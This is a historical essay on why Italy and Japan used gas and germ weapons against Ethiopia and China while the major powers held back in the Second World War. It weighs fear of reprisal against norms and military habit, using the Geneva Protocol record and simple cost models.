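# Chemical and biological attacks on opponents who could not reply in kind, 1935–1945

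## The ban on gas and germ weapons, and the question the two wars raise

Italy used chemical weapons, chiefly mustard gas, in its conquest of Ethiopia in 1935–36. Japan used several kinds of gas and deliberately spread disease in its war in China between 1937 and 1945. Neither Ethiopia nor China had comparable weapons to retaliate with. The major powers that fought one another in the Second World War had large stocks of gas, and Germany's included new and far deadlier nerve gases, but they did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Historians explain this contrast in several ways, and the wars in Ethiopia and China are one of the few tests of their explanations.

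### Gas in the First World War

Governments tried to ban gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. At The Hague in 1899 they agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, and a second conference in 1907 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons. Despite this, France fired tear gas at German troops in August 1914 and Germany tried shells filled with irritants that winter, both with little effect, according to *Gas Warfare*, Thomas Faith's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over trenches whose defenders were unprepared for it. Five months later the British released chlorine against the Germans at Loos by the same method. This was retaliation in kind, which means answering a gas or germ attack with a weapon of the same class. A country under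 attack may hit back with bombs or a blockade, but to retaliate in kind it needs gas of its own or an ally who will use gas on its behalf.

Chlorine forms hydrochloric acid in the airways and damages the lungs. Phosgene, which Germany first used against the British in December 1915, also attacks the lungs, but slowly. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a medical review, describes victims who seemed stable at first but whose lungs later filled with fluid. Mustard gas followed in July 1917 at Ypres, the town that gave it its other name, yperite. It is an oily liquid, yellow-brown when impure, that smells like garlic or horseradish. It blisters the skin, injures the eyes and airways, and contaminates ground for days.

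Sources disagree about which of these did the most harm, partly because they count different things. Compound Interest (2023), a chemistry education site, attributes about 85 per cent of gas deaths in the war to phosgene and its close relative diphosgene, and describes mustard gas as disabling many of its casualties but killing few. *Addition of Epidermal Growth Factor Improves the Rate of Sulfur Mustard Wound Healing*, a laboratory study of treatments, attributes 80 per cent of all gas casualties, fatal or not, to mustard gas. Faith attributes most casualties to phosgene, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent figure unless he means deaths. The totals are also rough. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, gives more than 100,000 dead and more than a million casualties, while Faith finds dependable figures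 for only four nations, which add up to 496,000 killed and wounded.

By February 1918, better masks and gas discipline (putting a mask on fast and keeping it on) spared soldiers the worst effects of gas, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Gas had become far less useful against a trained and equipped army than it had been against the men at Ypres in 1915.

Mustard gas was a partial exception. A mask protects a soldier's lungs and eyes but leaves his neck, hands and legs exposed, and the liquid burns any skin it reaches. It can also injure men who cross contaminated ground days after an attack. *Wound Healing of Cutaneous Sulfur Mustard Injuries*, a medical review, lists a suit, gloves and foot protection alongside the mask. British army doctors met the problem within days of the first attacks. In a 1920 paper, reprinted in part in *Wisdom from the past*,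 Stack, Coombs and Rolfe described 67 mustard gas patients who reached their hospital in late July 1917. Gas helmets had been used in 53 of the cases, but that count alone does not show how many men put them on in time.

### The other agents

Italy and Japan both drew on the range of chemical agents inherited from the First World War. Tear gas irritates the eyes and normally wears off within half an hour after a person leaves the cloud. Arsenic-based irritants are harsher, causing sneezing, pain and vomiting. Soldiers called them "mask breakers" because a vomiting man tends to pull off his mask, exposing himself to whatever comes next. Lewisite is an oily blistering liquid like mustard gas, but it is made from an arsenic compound and causes pain at once rather than after some hours. Doglia (2018), in *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal*, lists the Japanese colour codes: yellow for blistering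 agents, red for vomiting agents, green for tear gas and blue for agents that attack the lungs.

The biological weapons of this period were bacteria. Plague passes from rats to people through fleas and causes high fever and swollen lymph nodes. If it reaches the lungs, it can spread between people by coughing, and without treatment it is then almost always fatal. Cholera spreads through contaminated water and can kill within hours by dehydration. Typhoid spreads through contaminated food and water and causes weeks of fever. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but its spores survive for years in soil and can infect people through the skin, gut or lungs.

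Experts who advised the League of Nations in 1923 and 1924 doubted that germ weapons would be useful to an army. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) summarises their reasons: nobody could measure or confine the spread of an epidemic, it would strike civilians and cross borders, and many germs would not survive being fired in a shell. The only method they considered dangerous was dropping glass globes full of germs from an aeroplane.

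### What the Geneva Protocol forbids

The peace treaties after 1918 barred Germany and its allies from making gas. In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty at Washington that would have banned the use of gas, but it never came into force because France objected to its submarine provisions. The agreement that did come into force grew out of a conference on regulating the arms trade, held under the League at Geneva in May 1925, where the American delegation proposed a ban on the export of poison gas.

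In Zanders's account of the committee debates, countries without a chemical industry saw that an export ban would leave them with no reply to a neighbour that made its own gas. General Alberto de Marinis, the Italian delegate, agreed. He argued that a ban on trade mattered much less than an undertaking by all states not to use gas, since without that undertaking the producing countries would gain a disproportionate advantage. Ten years later Italy was itself the producing country, at war with Ethiopia, which made no gas. The delegates also had no workable way to tell a war gas from an industrial chemical, because chlorine disinfects water and dye makers need phosgene. The conference also had no mandate to negotiate disarmament.

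The delegates settled on a separate document of barely a page, the Geneva Protocol (1925), which took most of its wording from the Washington treaty. It bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but it leaves states free to develop, produce and stockpile these weapons and provides for no inspections. It covers germ weapons because Poland's delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, argued that they were cheap, easy to make in secret and impossible to confine once released.

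The governments that joined the Protocol "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders reads this wording as a contract, under which a party owes nothing to a colony, a rebel force or a state that has not joined. He also takes it to mean that if one belligerent breaks the agreement, its enemy may answer with the same weapons.

Many governments spelled this out in reservations, which are conditions that a state attaches when it joins a treaty. France, the first great power to ratify, declared in 1926 that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke the rules. Britain and the Soviet Union made the same reservations. The Dutch reservation was narrower and allowed only the use of gas in reply to gas. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross in the Ethiopian war, interprets the reservations as a sign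 that states doubted others would carry out the Protocol as written. For the states that made them, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the banned weapons first.

A weakness of the ban was its remedy for a gas attack, which was to release the victim from its own promise not to use gas. This could help only a state that had gas to use, and Ethiopia had none.

A reprisal, as distinct from retaliation in kind, is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits in response to an enemy's unlawful act, to make the enemy stop. Using gas in response to gas can be a reprisal, but some governments have claimed the right to use gas in response to other offences, and Italy later made that claim about Ethiopia.

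### Who had joined

Most of the dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database, the Dutch government's register of treaties, and the reservations from NTI's list.

| State | Position by the time of the wars | Reserved a right to retaliate in kind |
|---|---|---|
| France | Party from 10 May 1926 | Yes |
| Italy | Party from 3 April 1928 | No |
| Soviet Union | Party from 5 April 1928 | Yes |
| Germany | Party from 25 April 1929 | No |
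| China | Party from August 1929 | No |
| Britain | Party from 9 April 1930 | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Party from September or October 1935 | No |
| Japan | Signed in 1925, ratified only in 1970 | Not a party |
| United States | Signed in 1925, ratified only in 1975 | Not a party |

Sources disagree about when Ethiopia became a party to the Protocol, and the date matters because the Protocol binds a party only towards other parties. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, give 20 September 1935, an American edition of the Protocol gives 18 September, and the Dutch register gives 7 October, after Italy's invasion on 3 October. The treaty's rules probably explain the gap. A state that joins without having signed sends its accession to the French government, and the accession takes effect on the day France gives notice of it, so Ethiopia may well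 have applied in September and become a party in October. Whichever date is right, the Protocol was in force between the two countries before December 1935, when Grip and Hart place the first Italian gas attacks that they treat as established.

There is a smaller discrepancy of the same sort over China's accession, which the American edition dates to 7 August 1929 and the Dutch register to 24 August. Both dates are nearly eight years before the war with Japan. In June 1937, a month before that war began, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, gave Parliament a list that appears in Hansard as *Gas Warfare (Geneva Protocol)*. It shows China as a party, and Japan and the United States as having signed but not ratified. The US Senate had never voted on ratification because the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry had lobbied so hard against it.

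Italy therefore broke a treaty obligation to Ethiopia. Japan had no such obligation to China under the Protocol, although by 1943 the American government held that the ban on first use had become customary law, which binds states even if they have not ratified a treaty. Membership in the Protocol is also a poor predictor of who used gas, since Italy used it after joining without conditions, while the United States refrained even though it had not joined.

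### The two wars

The conventional campaign in Ethiopia began with the Italian invasion of 3 October 1935 and ended in May 1936, when Emperor Haile Selassie left the country and Italy annexed it. Grip and Hart give figures of about 110,000 Italian soldiers and some 800,000 Ethiopians. Both numbers are rough, and other counts of the Italian force by the end of the campaign are several times higher. Italy was clearly better equipped, with tanks, modern artillery and an initial 300 aircraft, and it controlled the air. The Ethiopians had outdated rifles and guns, many of their soldiers carried spears, and only the Imperial Guard of about 15,000 men was well trained and equipped by local standards. The Ethiopians had no gas, and they lacked the protection needed against mustard gas. Most wore sandals or went barefoot, and their light clothing left skin bare.

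Japan had occupied Manchuria, in China's north-east, since 1931. Full-scale war followed in July 1937 after a clash near Beijing, and lasted until Japan's surrender in August 1945. Japanese forces took Shanghai and the capital, Nanjing, before the end of 1937 and Wuhan in October 1938. The Chinese government withdrew inland to Chongqing, and the front then moved little for several years. China had far more men to draw on, but Japan had a stronger air force and navy, more artillery and tanks, and an industry that could replace its losses. That industry included a gas factory on the island of Ōkunoshima, whose output, Doglia writes, went almost exclusively to the war in China. Chinese armies had no gas arsenal, and too few masks and too little protective clothing for their troops. China's position changed in December 1941, when it gained allies that did have gas, the United States and Britain.

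### The question

The simplest explanation for the contrast is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Germany and Britain each had to expect gas in return for gas and held back, whereas Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China had no such reply to fear from their victims. The main rival explanation is a norm, a shared standard of conduct that people follow, or feel bound to excuse breaking, regardless of any threat of retaliation. If a norm against gas restrained the major powers, its failure to protect Ethiopia and China needs explaining. It may have covered only some peoples. The Protocol refers to "the general opinion of the civilised world", and governments of the 1930s did not all count Ethiopians or Chinese as part of that world.

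A further difficulty is that most of the soldiers who could not answer with gas also had no masks or suits, and gas is most effective against unprotected men. A commander who ignored retaliation and norms and considered only where gas would be useful could therefore have picked the same victims. The fact that gas was used on the weak is not enough to explain the attackers' choices, so the record of both wars must also be read for what they expected, what they feared, and whether they held back when the victim or its allies could reply. Does the contrast between these two wars and the restraint among the major powers show that fear of reprisal, rather than norms, kept those powers from using gas?

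## The view that fear of reprisal produced the restraint

Soon after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, wanted the United States to announce that it would observe the Geneva Protocol even though it had not ratified it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected in private. He argued that Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan had used it in China, and that "the only deterrent is fear of our retaliation". He expected a public promise of restraint to make the United States look weak. *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985), a history of the American debate, quotes the exchange.

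Many later writers agree with Stimson. In *The Proliferation of Chemical Weapons*, a study for the US Army War College, Weekly (1989) ranks fear of retaliation as the most effective of five kinds of restraint, ahead of military, political, moral and legal ones. *Holding Their Breath* (2024), EuropeNow's review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, is more cautious, noting that the Axis states knew their enemies had gas and were "presumably deterred". This caution is fair, because the absence of gas attacks does not by itself establish why there were none.

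### The attacker's calculation

The view rests on a comparison of gains and costs. A government uses gas when

g > n + s + qL

Here g is the military gain from the attack, and n is the cost of breaking a norm, such as protest at home or lost standing abroad. The term s is the outside punishment the government expects, such as sanctions or prosecution. The chance that the enemy retaliates in kind is q, and L is the damage this retaliation would do.

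Suppose, in arbitrary units, that g = 10, n = 3, s = 2 and L = 30, and that an opponent with its own gas would retaliate with probability q = 0.4. The expected damage from retaliation is 0.4 × 30 = 12. Adding n and s brings the total to 17, which is more than the gain of 10, so the attacker holds back. Against an opponent that cannot retaliate in kind, q is zero. The attacker's scruples and fear of sanctions are unchanged, but the total falls to 5, so he uses gas.

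The chance of retaliation needed to stop the attacker is (g − n − s)/L, which here is 5/30, or one in six. An ally's promise to retaliate could therefore protect a country that has no gas, even if he thinks the ally is probably bluffing. The table adds that case and one more.

| Opponent | g | n + s | q | Total cost | Does the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own gas | 10 | 5 | 0.4 | 17 | No |
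| No gas, no masks or suits | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| No gas, but an ally may retaliate | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 11 | No |
| No gas, but good masks and suits | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |

The last row is a problem for this view because the attacker abstains even though nobody could retaliate. Masks and suits cut the gain from 10 to 4. Germany and Britain had both trained and equipped their troops against gas, so its low military usefulness could have kept them from using it even without fear of retaliation.

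Retaliation could also come from the victim's ally, in another part of the world. In December 1943, after heavy American losses on the Pacific island of Tarawa, General William Porter, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, asked to use gas against Japan. He argued that American air superiority removed the danger of a Japanese reply. General Thomas Handy of the Army's Operations Division answered that Germany might then use gas against the coming landings in France. According to American Heritage, the Army turned Porter down mainly for such military reasons.

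In July 1944, angered by German V-1 attacks on England, Winston Churchill told his military advisers that he wanted "a cold-blooded calculation made as to how it would pay us" to use gas. He would consider using it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. His advisers replied that gas would divert aircraft from more effective bombing, would not be decisive, and would probably bring devastating retaliation on England and perhaps on Allied prisoners. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". His advisers had given military reasons, but the remark about parsons suggests that he expected moral opposition as well.

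### "No gas" as a tacit limit

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980), an American economist, explained the restraint as a largely unspoken agreement. Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, so a limit will hold only if each side can guess that the other will recognise it. "No gas" was simple enough for both sides to settle on without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling could imagine several partial limits, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and he thought some of them might have been more even-handed. Once a limit exists, he argued, a government may accept a limited defeat rather than break it, because the two sides might not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

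In his later book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that the Geneva Protocol supplied a ready-made rule that both sides could keep if they chose, but did not itself explain why nobody used gas. The rule was "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". Long extracts from the book appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026).

Two episodes fit his account that both sides watched closely for any step towards gas warfare. Weekly repeats a story from the Anzio beachhead in Italy, where a German shell hit an Allied store of gas shells and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The American commander sent word to his German counterpart that he did not intend to use gas. Before the Normandy landings, General Eisenhower planned to use white phosphorus, which makes smoke but also burns people. British military chiefs feared that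 Germany would treat this as a breach of the Protocol and reply with gas. Eisenhower refused to change the plan, and no gas attack followed.

Italy's attacks in Ethiopia and Japan's in China are harder to reconcile with Schelling's account. If "no gas" was the only workable limit, these attacks should have destroyed it, but they did not. Weekly, following the writer Robin Ranger, concludes that in practice a major power could use some gas as long as it did not threaten the other major powers' interest in the general ban. The limit that held was therefore narrower than the one Schelling described. It covered only opponents who could reply in kind, and the major powers evidently found that distinction clear enough to observe.

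### Why restraint can last, and when it cannot

Schelling's argument depends on enemies facing the same choice day after day, which game theorists call a repeated game. Suppose each side refrains from gas until the other uses it, and then uses gas for the rest of the war. Let d be the net gain from striking first, before the enemy replies, so that d = g − n − s. Let c be what the attacker loses in each later period, compared with mutual restraint, once both sides are using gas. Let δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one. It is low for a government that is desperate or expects the war to end soon.

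A government that breaks the rule gains d now and loses δc + δ²c + δ³c and so on later, which adds up to δc/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds when

d ≤ δc/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ d/(d + c)

If d and c are both 5, each government must value the next period at least half as much as the present one. The rule can hold without a court to enforce it, but only if the enemy is willing to retaliate and the war lasts long enough for the retaliation to hurt.

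By this reasoning, restraint is weakest near the end of a war, and Allied leaders did worry about that. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas on the island of Okinawa in early 1945. He later said that the main obstacle was British fear that Germany, with only weeks left, would start using gas in Europe. Germany collapsed without using it, which the repeated-game argument has trouble explaining, since a regime about to fall has little future to protect. Weekly answers that Germany's defences were by then so weak that starting a gas war would have been suicidal.

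The argument fails when the victim cannot reply in kind. The victim cannot use gas to make later periods worse for the attacker, so c is zero, and δc/(1 − δ) is zero however highly the attacker values the future. Restraint then holds only if d is zero or less, which means that the attacker's losses from violating norms and from outside punishment must together at least equal its gain from the attack. Schelling wrote that the essence of reprisal is "an action that had been withheld" and that could go on being withheld if the other side kept its part of the bargain. Ethiopia had no gas to withhold, so Italy could not gain Ethiopian restraint in exchange for its own.

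A weaker side usually has something else to bargain with, such as prisoners or its ability to refuse to surrender. Schelling's example is Japan in 1945, which could still order its soldiers on scattered Pacific islands to lay down their arms. This bargaining power can raise c above zero. But Schelling also observed that governments tend to respond to an act with one of the same kind, partly because the similarity makes clear what they are responding to. An attacker may not see a refusal to surrender, or harsher treatment of prisoners, as retaliation for using gas in particular.

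### Threats on behalf of allies

The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon treated the subject as a problem of deterrence in *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984). His shorter study, *Pressing at the Limits*, quotes the threats by which the Allies tried to protect one another. On 10 May 1942, after Stalin warned that Germany was preparing to use gas on the eastern front, Churchill promised to treat such an attack "exactly as if it were used against ourselves" and to respond with gas on German towns and cities. On 5 June President Franklin Roosevelt, responding to repeated allegations that Japan had used gas in China, threatened retaliation in kind if Japan continued to do so there or used gas against any other member of the United Nations, as the alliance called itself. A year later he extended the threat to all the Axis powers and pledged that the United States would never use gas first.

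These promises were meant to raise q for countries that could not retaliate well enough by themselves. According to Moon, they were also meant to hold the alliance together while the Soviet Union and China were complaining that their allies did too little of the fighting.

The limits of gas threats as a deterrent became clear in September 1944, when the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small group that the main Jewish organisations had disowned, asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. Senior officers who advised the Chiefs drafted a refusal. They expected that Germany would continue the killing regardless and that retaliation would start an unrestricted gas war with heavy civilian and military losses. "If gas warfare is threatened, we must be prepared to carry out the threat," they wrote, and American preparations were still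 behind schedule. In the end, the Joint Chiefs answered only that the proposal lay outside their responsibility.

Moon thinks a better-supported request would probably have failed too. The promises covered members of a military coalition, and the Jews of occupied Europe had no government or army in it. His later article, *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, describes American gas policy as reflecting the alliance and finds that conduct sometimes conflicted with the declarations. On this account, a powerful country's gas did little for a defenceless people unless that country had its own reasons to act for them.

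### An army that did not want the weapon

Frederic Brown, an American army officer, accepts only part of the reprisal view. His *Chemical Warfare* (1968), a study of the political, military, economic and psychological restraints on gas between 1919 and 1945, concludes that a lack of military interest kept the question of first use from reaching civilian leaders. The biologist Matthew Meselson quotes the book at length in his review, *Why Not Poison?* (1969). Brown had no doubt that gas worked when only one side had it, but "once the enemy retaliated, the game did not appear worth the candle". Soldiers would have to eat, sleep and fight in protective gear. Cleaning a mile of contaminated road was an enormous job, and gas added to the supply burden without replacing any other weapon.

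Brown describes a loss of military gain more than a fear of ruined cities. Even if retaliation caused no lasting damage, it would cancel the advantage that made gas attractive. In the inequality, the enemy's ability to reply therefore lowers g as well as raising qL.

The final months of the Pacific war help distinguish these explanations. Germany's surrender in May 1945 ended the danger of German retaliation. By American Heritage's figures, the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan 7,500. On 29 May Marshall proposed using gas against Japanese troops who were fighting to the death, and General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use it. Army planners wrote a paper in favour of using gas and expected only limited Japanese retaliation, mostly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Support for using gas grew as the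 danger of retaliation shrank, but American casualties were rising over the same months and would also have increased support.

Yet the United States did not use gas. Brown attributes this chiefly to military disinterest. He argues that the military had spent years planning only to retaliate, which left its forward areas unprepared to strike first. *Chemical and Biological Warfare as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a reference book, describes American forces as well prepared, with munitions already in Australia, Hawaii and the Philippine island of Luzon, so the forward areas may have been better supplied than Brown thought. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had condemned gas as contrary to Christian ethics and the laws of war, and he later reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's public pledge. Japan surrendered in August, before the planned invasion, and the proposal apparently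 never reached President Truman. Fear of Japanese retaliation was at most a small part of the reason, and nobody can know whether the other obstacles would still have prevented the use of gas during a costly invasion.

Schelling, Brown and Moon therefore imply different things about a country that is the only one with gas. On Schelling's account, the threat that enforced the tacit agreement is gone. Brown's account implies that the country would still be slow to use gas, because officers who have neglected the weapon need time to want it and prepare it. Moon's work suggests that the outcome depends partly on whether the victim's allies would risk a gas war themselves.

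### What the view predicts

If fear of reprisal was the main restraint, the use of gas should depend on whether the victim or its allies could reply. The most useful test cases are opponents who had masks but no gas, or gas but few masks, because the reprisal view and simple military usefulness predict different outcomes for them. American planning before the war offers some support for the reprisal view. Trefz, in *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*, cites Moon's finding that a 1938 war plan against Japan authorised toxic gas from the start of hostilities, when no enemy could bomb the United States with gas. This was only a plan, and Roosevelt later ruled out first use. The wider record is less favourable. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, counted about 200 wars since 1918 and found that gas had been used in only a few. Many of the countries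 in those wars had no gas, which weakens the objection, but some did. According to Weekly, American commanders in Korea asked to use gas against poorly protected armies and did not get permission.

The view also implies that leaders would cite fear of retaliation in private, as Stimson and Handy did. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told interrogators at Nuremberg that Germany had not used gas in Normandy because retaliation would have crippled its transport, which still relied heavily on horses. He said this as a prisoner after the defeat, so it is weaker evidence than a wartime document. The political scientists Richard Price, Nina Tannenwald and Jeffrey Legro, who give more weight to norms or military habits, can cite private statements such as Leahy's as evidence against the view.

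A third prediction is that a credible new threat should stop an attacker already using gas. Japan had been using gas in China for years when Roosevelt issued his warning in June 1942, so Japan's later conduct is an unusually direct test of this prediction.

### Mistaken beliefs about enemy stocks

The main objection to the reprisal view is that governments often badly misjudged what their enemies could do. Germany discovered the nerve gas tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, and the Allies had nothing comparable. Yet in May 1943 Hitler's chemical warfare expert, Otto Ambros, told him that Britain and the United States probably had both gases and could produce more of them than Germany. Weekly attributes the mistake to German officials' assumption that the Allies had spent twenty years on research that the 1919 peace treaty had forced Germany to hide or give up. In fact the Allies had worked mainly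 on defence, and Britain entered the war with only a small quantity of mustard gas. If actual stocks had decided the matter, Germany would have had strong reasons to use its advantage.

Defenders of the view can reply that deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, argues that a threat can succeed even if carrying it out would badly hurt the side making it, provided the other side believes it. The q and L in the inequality are thus the attacker's estimates, and a mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve gas could deter Hitler as well as an actual Allied nerve gas could. By 1943 the Allies also had mustard gas and enough bombers to drop it on German cities.

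This reply saves the view but makes it harder to test, since almost any restraint can be explained by supposing that the leader feared something. Testing it requires independent evidence of what he believed. The evidence about Ambros offers some, but it is ambiguous. Weekly mentions speculation that Ambros and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, exaggerated Allied capabilities to keep Hitler from starting a gas war. If they did, Hitler may have held back from fear, but his advisers had already decided against gas and were using his fear to prevent its use.

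Schmidt, a historian of chemical weapons research, quotes a different explanation from Edward Spiers, that "lack of preparedness" was a principal reason the major powers did not use chemical or biological weapons against each other. This explanation fits the opening years of the war, when stocks were small, better than it fits 1944, when both sides had large stocks.

Hitler's policy on germ weapons fits the reprisal view poorly. He received false reports that the Allies planned to attack German agriculture with ticks and beetles. In 1942 he ordered extreme efforts on defence but forbade any preparation for a German germ attack. If he had been relying on fear of reprisal to deter an Allied attack, he would have wanted germ weapons of his own to threaten with.

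## The view that norms and military habits produced the restraint

Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities and sank merchant ships without warning, although each had the bombers and submarines to retaliate. Fear of retaliation did not prevent either campaign, so it is less obvious that it prevented a gas war. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald ask why governments came to treat gas as a different kind of weapon from fire bombs. Jeffrey Legro, also a political scientist, asks why some limits on the fighting held while others collapsed, and attributes the difference to the habits of armies, navies and air forces.

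### Why gas and not fire bombs

In *Norms and Deterrence*, a chapter published in 1996, Price and Tannenwald accept that leaders feared gas, but object that the reprisal view takes this fear for granted. They ask why it should have restrained governments when the fear of incendiary raids, or of submarine attacks on civilian shipping, did not. They answer that statesmen had for decades spoken of gas as different from other weapons, one that armies might never use, and they call this norm a taboo. The first gas attack of a war would therefore be a political event in a way that the first use of a new type of bomb would not.

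On this account, the norm has much of its effect before any leader calculates whether to use gas. The reprisal view's decision inequality includes the norm only as n, the disadvantage of breaking it. If Price and Tannenwald are right, the norm also raises L, because leaders dread gas more than equal destruction by other means, and lowers g, because an army that has never made gas a normal part of its equipment gains less by using it.

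Historians often list unprepared armies as a separate, practical cause of the restraint, alongside mutual warnings and a general abhorrence of gas. Price and Tannenwald reply that the lack of preparation itself needs explaining, and they argue that legal and moral opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon like artillery. Brown's simpler explanation, which requires no taboo, is that officers neglected gas because they disliked fighting in masks and suits. The two explanations are compatible, because an officer who expects his government to forbid a weapon has little reason to plan for it.

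Their other main argument is that governments passed up opportunities to use gas. They list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as conflicts in which nobody used gas, even though nobody had to fear retaliation in kind. They add the American campaign against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective.

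Some of these examples are weaker than others. American forces used tear gas heavily in Vietnam, and French troops in Algeria used irritant gas against fighters hiding in caves, so those two wars show at most restraint with the deadlier agents. In Korea, China's Soviet ally had gas. In the Pacific, using gas risked a German reply in Europe until Germany surrendered, only three months before the war ended. The remaining evidence is still a problem for supporters of the reprisal view, who need another explanation for each war in which a country with gas held back against an opponent without it.

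Price and Tannenwald argue that soldiers never settled whether gas was worth using and that military staffs judged it favourably on many occasions, which weakens the obvious explanation that armies held back because gas had too little military value. They also note that defensive measures could do more against gas than against any other new offensive weapon of the period, yet gas had the most fearsome reputation. That reputation is hard to explain from the weapon's effects on a trained army in masks.

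### How gas acquired its stigma

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2018, first published in 1997), Price traces the reputation of chemical weapons to a chain of accidents. His chapter with Tannenwald gives a short version of the history. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas largely because they thought the ban unimportant, since no such shell existed. Later negotiators could present each new prohibition as a restatement of an old one, and Price and Tannenwald doubt that negotiators would have agreed on a ban between the wars without the 1899 precedent.

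The next accident was a publicity campaign. After 1918 the chemical industry wanted tariffs, and the gas warfare departments in the United States and Britain wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts. Both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening scenarios for their own purposes, so hardly anyone disputed them. The campaign backfired by persuading governments to try again for a ban.

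At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and to prohibit only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, instead pushed through a clause banning all first use. He would have accepted the narrower limits if he had met stiff opposition, but the other delegates thought the clause repeated earlier bans and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Geneva Protocol later adopted this clause.

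Moon (2008) argues in *The development of the norm against the use of poison* that the rule against chemical and biological weapons builds on an older, long-standing taboo against poison, though he elsewhere treats restraint in the Second World War as a problem of deterrence. Military manuals used the taboo to separate soldierly conduct from crime, and it drew on a horror of treachery and unseen harm. If he is right, gas was more likely to be banned than Price's accidents suggest. But an inherited horror of poison cannot be the whole explanation, because armies on both sides overcame it within months in 1915.

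Not everyone at first accepted that gas was especially cruel. Germany defended its chlorine attacks as no crueller than tearing men apart with artillery. In the American debate over ratifying the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that a ban would force soldiers to bayonet and machine-gun enemies whom they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm. Price and Tannenwald observe that this defence later disappeared. Neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s tried to justify gas as a humane weapon, and they take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

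In an interview for BackStory's history programme *Rules of Engagement*, Price says the taboo on gas hardened because people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas, and because each decade without gas made its use harder to imagine. This suggests some caution about the 1930s, since a taboo that grew stronger through disuse would have been weaker in 1935 than at the end of the century. In 1935, only seventeen years had passed since a war in which every major army had used gas.

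### A norm for "civilised" states

Price and Tannenwald argue that the norm against gas offered limited protection from the start, so its failure to protect weak victims does not show that there was no norm. The Hague declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and it ceased to apply if a non-signatory joined the fighting. Signing such agreements was one way a state qualified as "civilised", a standing that European states had first defined for themselves. Refraining from gas became part of how these states saw themselves, which made it difficult for them to use gas on one another as an ordinary weapon but did much less to protect people they did not regard as civilised.

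Reed's speech, in which he imagined gassing "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war", shows how natural the distinction seemed. Italy similarly argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Ethiopia had belonged to the League of Nations since 1923, so Italy was trying to deny it a status that it formally held. As late as 1988, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas by reminding his critics that they lived on "a civilized continent".

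After the Ethiopian war, some observers expected gas to be used routinely in the next European war. Others thought a war between industrial nations would differ from a colonial campaign, and they turned out to be right. Price and Tannenwald conclude that Italy's conduct in Africa is poor evidence about what restrained governments in Europe, because the norm against gas could be strong there and weak in Africa.

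The value of n, the attacker's reluctance to break the norm, depends on the victim. Suppose again that the military gain is 10 and the expected outside punishment is 2. If n is 9 for a European enemy, the attacker holds back even when that enemy has no gas. He attacks Ethiopians if n is only 3 for them. The reprisal view predicts the same attack. Ethiopia had no gas and was also the country Europeans ranked lowest, so the choice of victim cannot decide between the two explanations.

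This argument is in some tension with the list of passed-over opportunities. Most of the wars on that list were fought in Asia or Africa, against people whom the governments of the 1930s would not have counted as fully civilised. If the norm left such people out, it cannot explain the restraint shown toward them. Price and Tannenwald could answer that the norm widened after 1945 as colonies became states, which is plausible and fits their claim that the taboo grew stronger. But the United States also did not use gas against the Japanese in 1945, at the end of a war full of racial hatred. If the norm explains restraint and its limits explain every breach, the account can fit almost any record unless someone fixes those limits beforehand.

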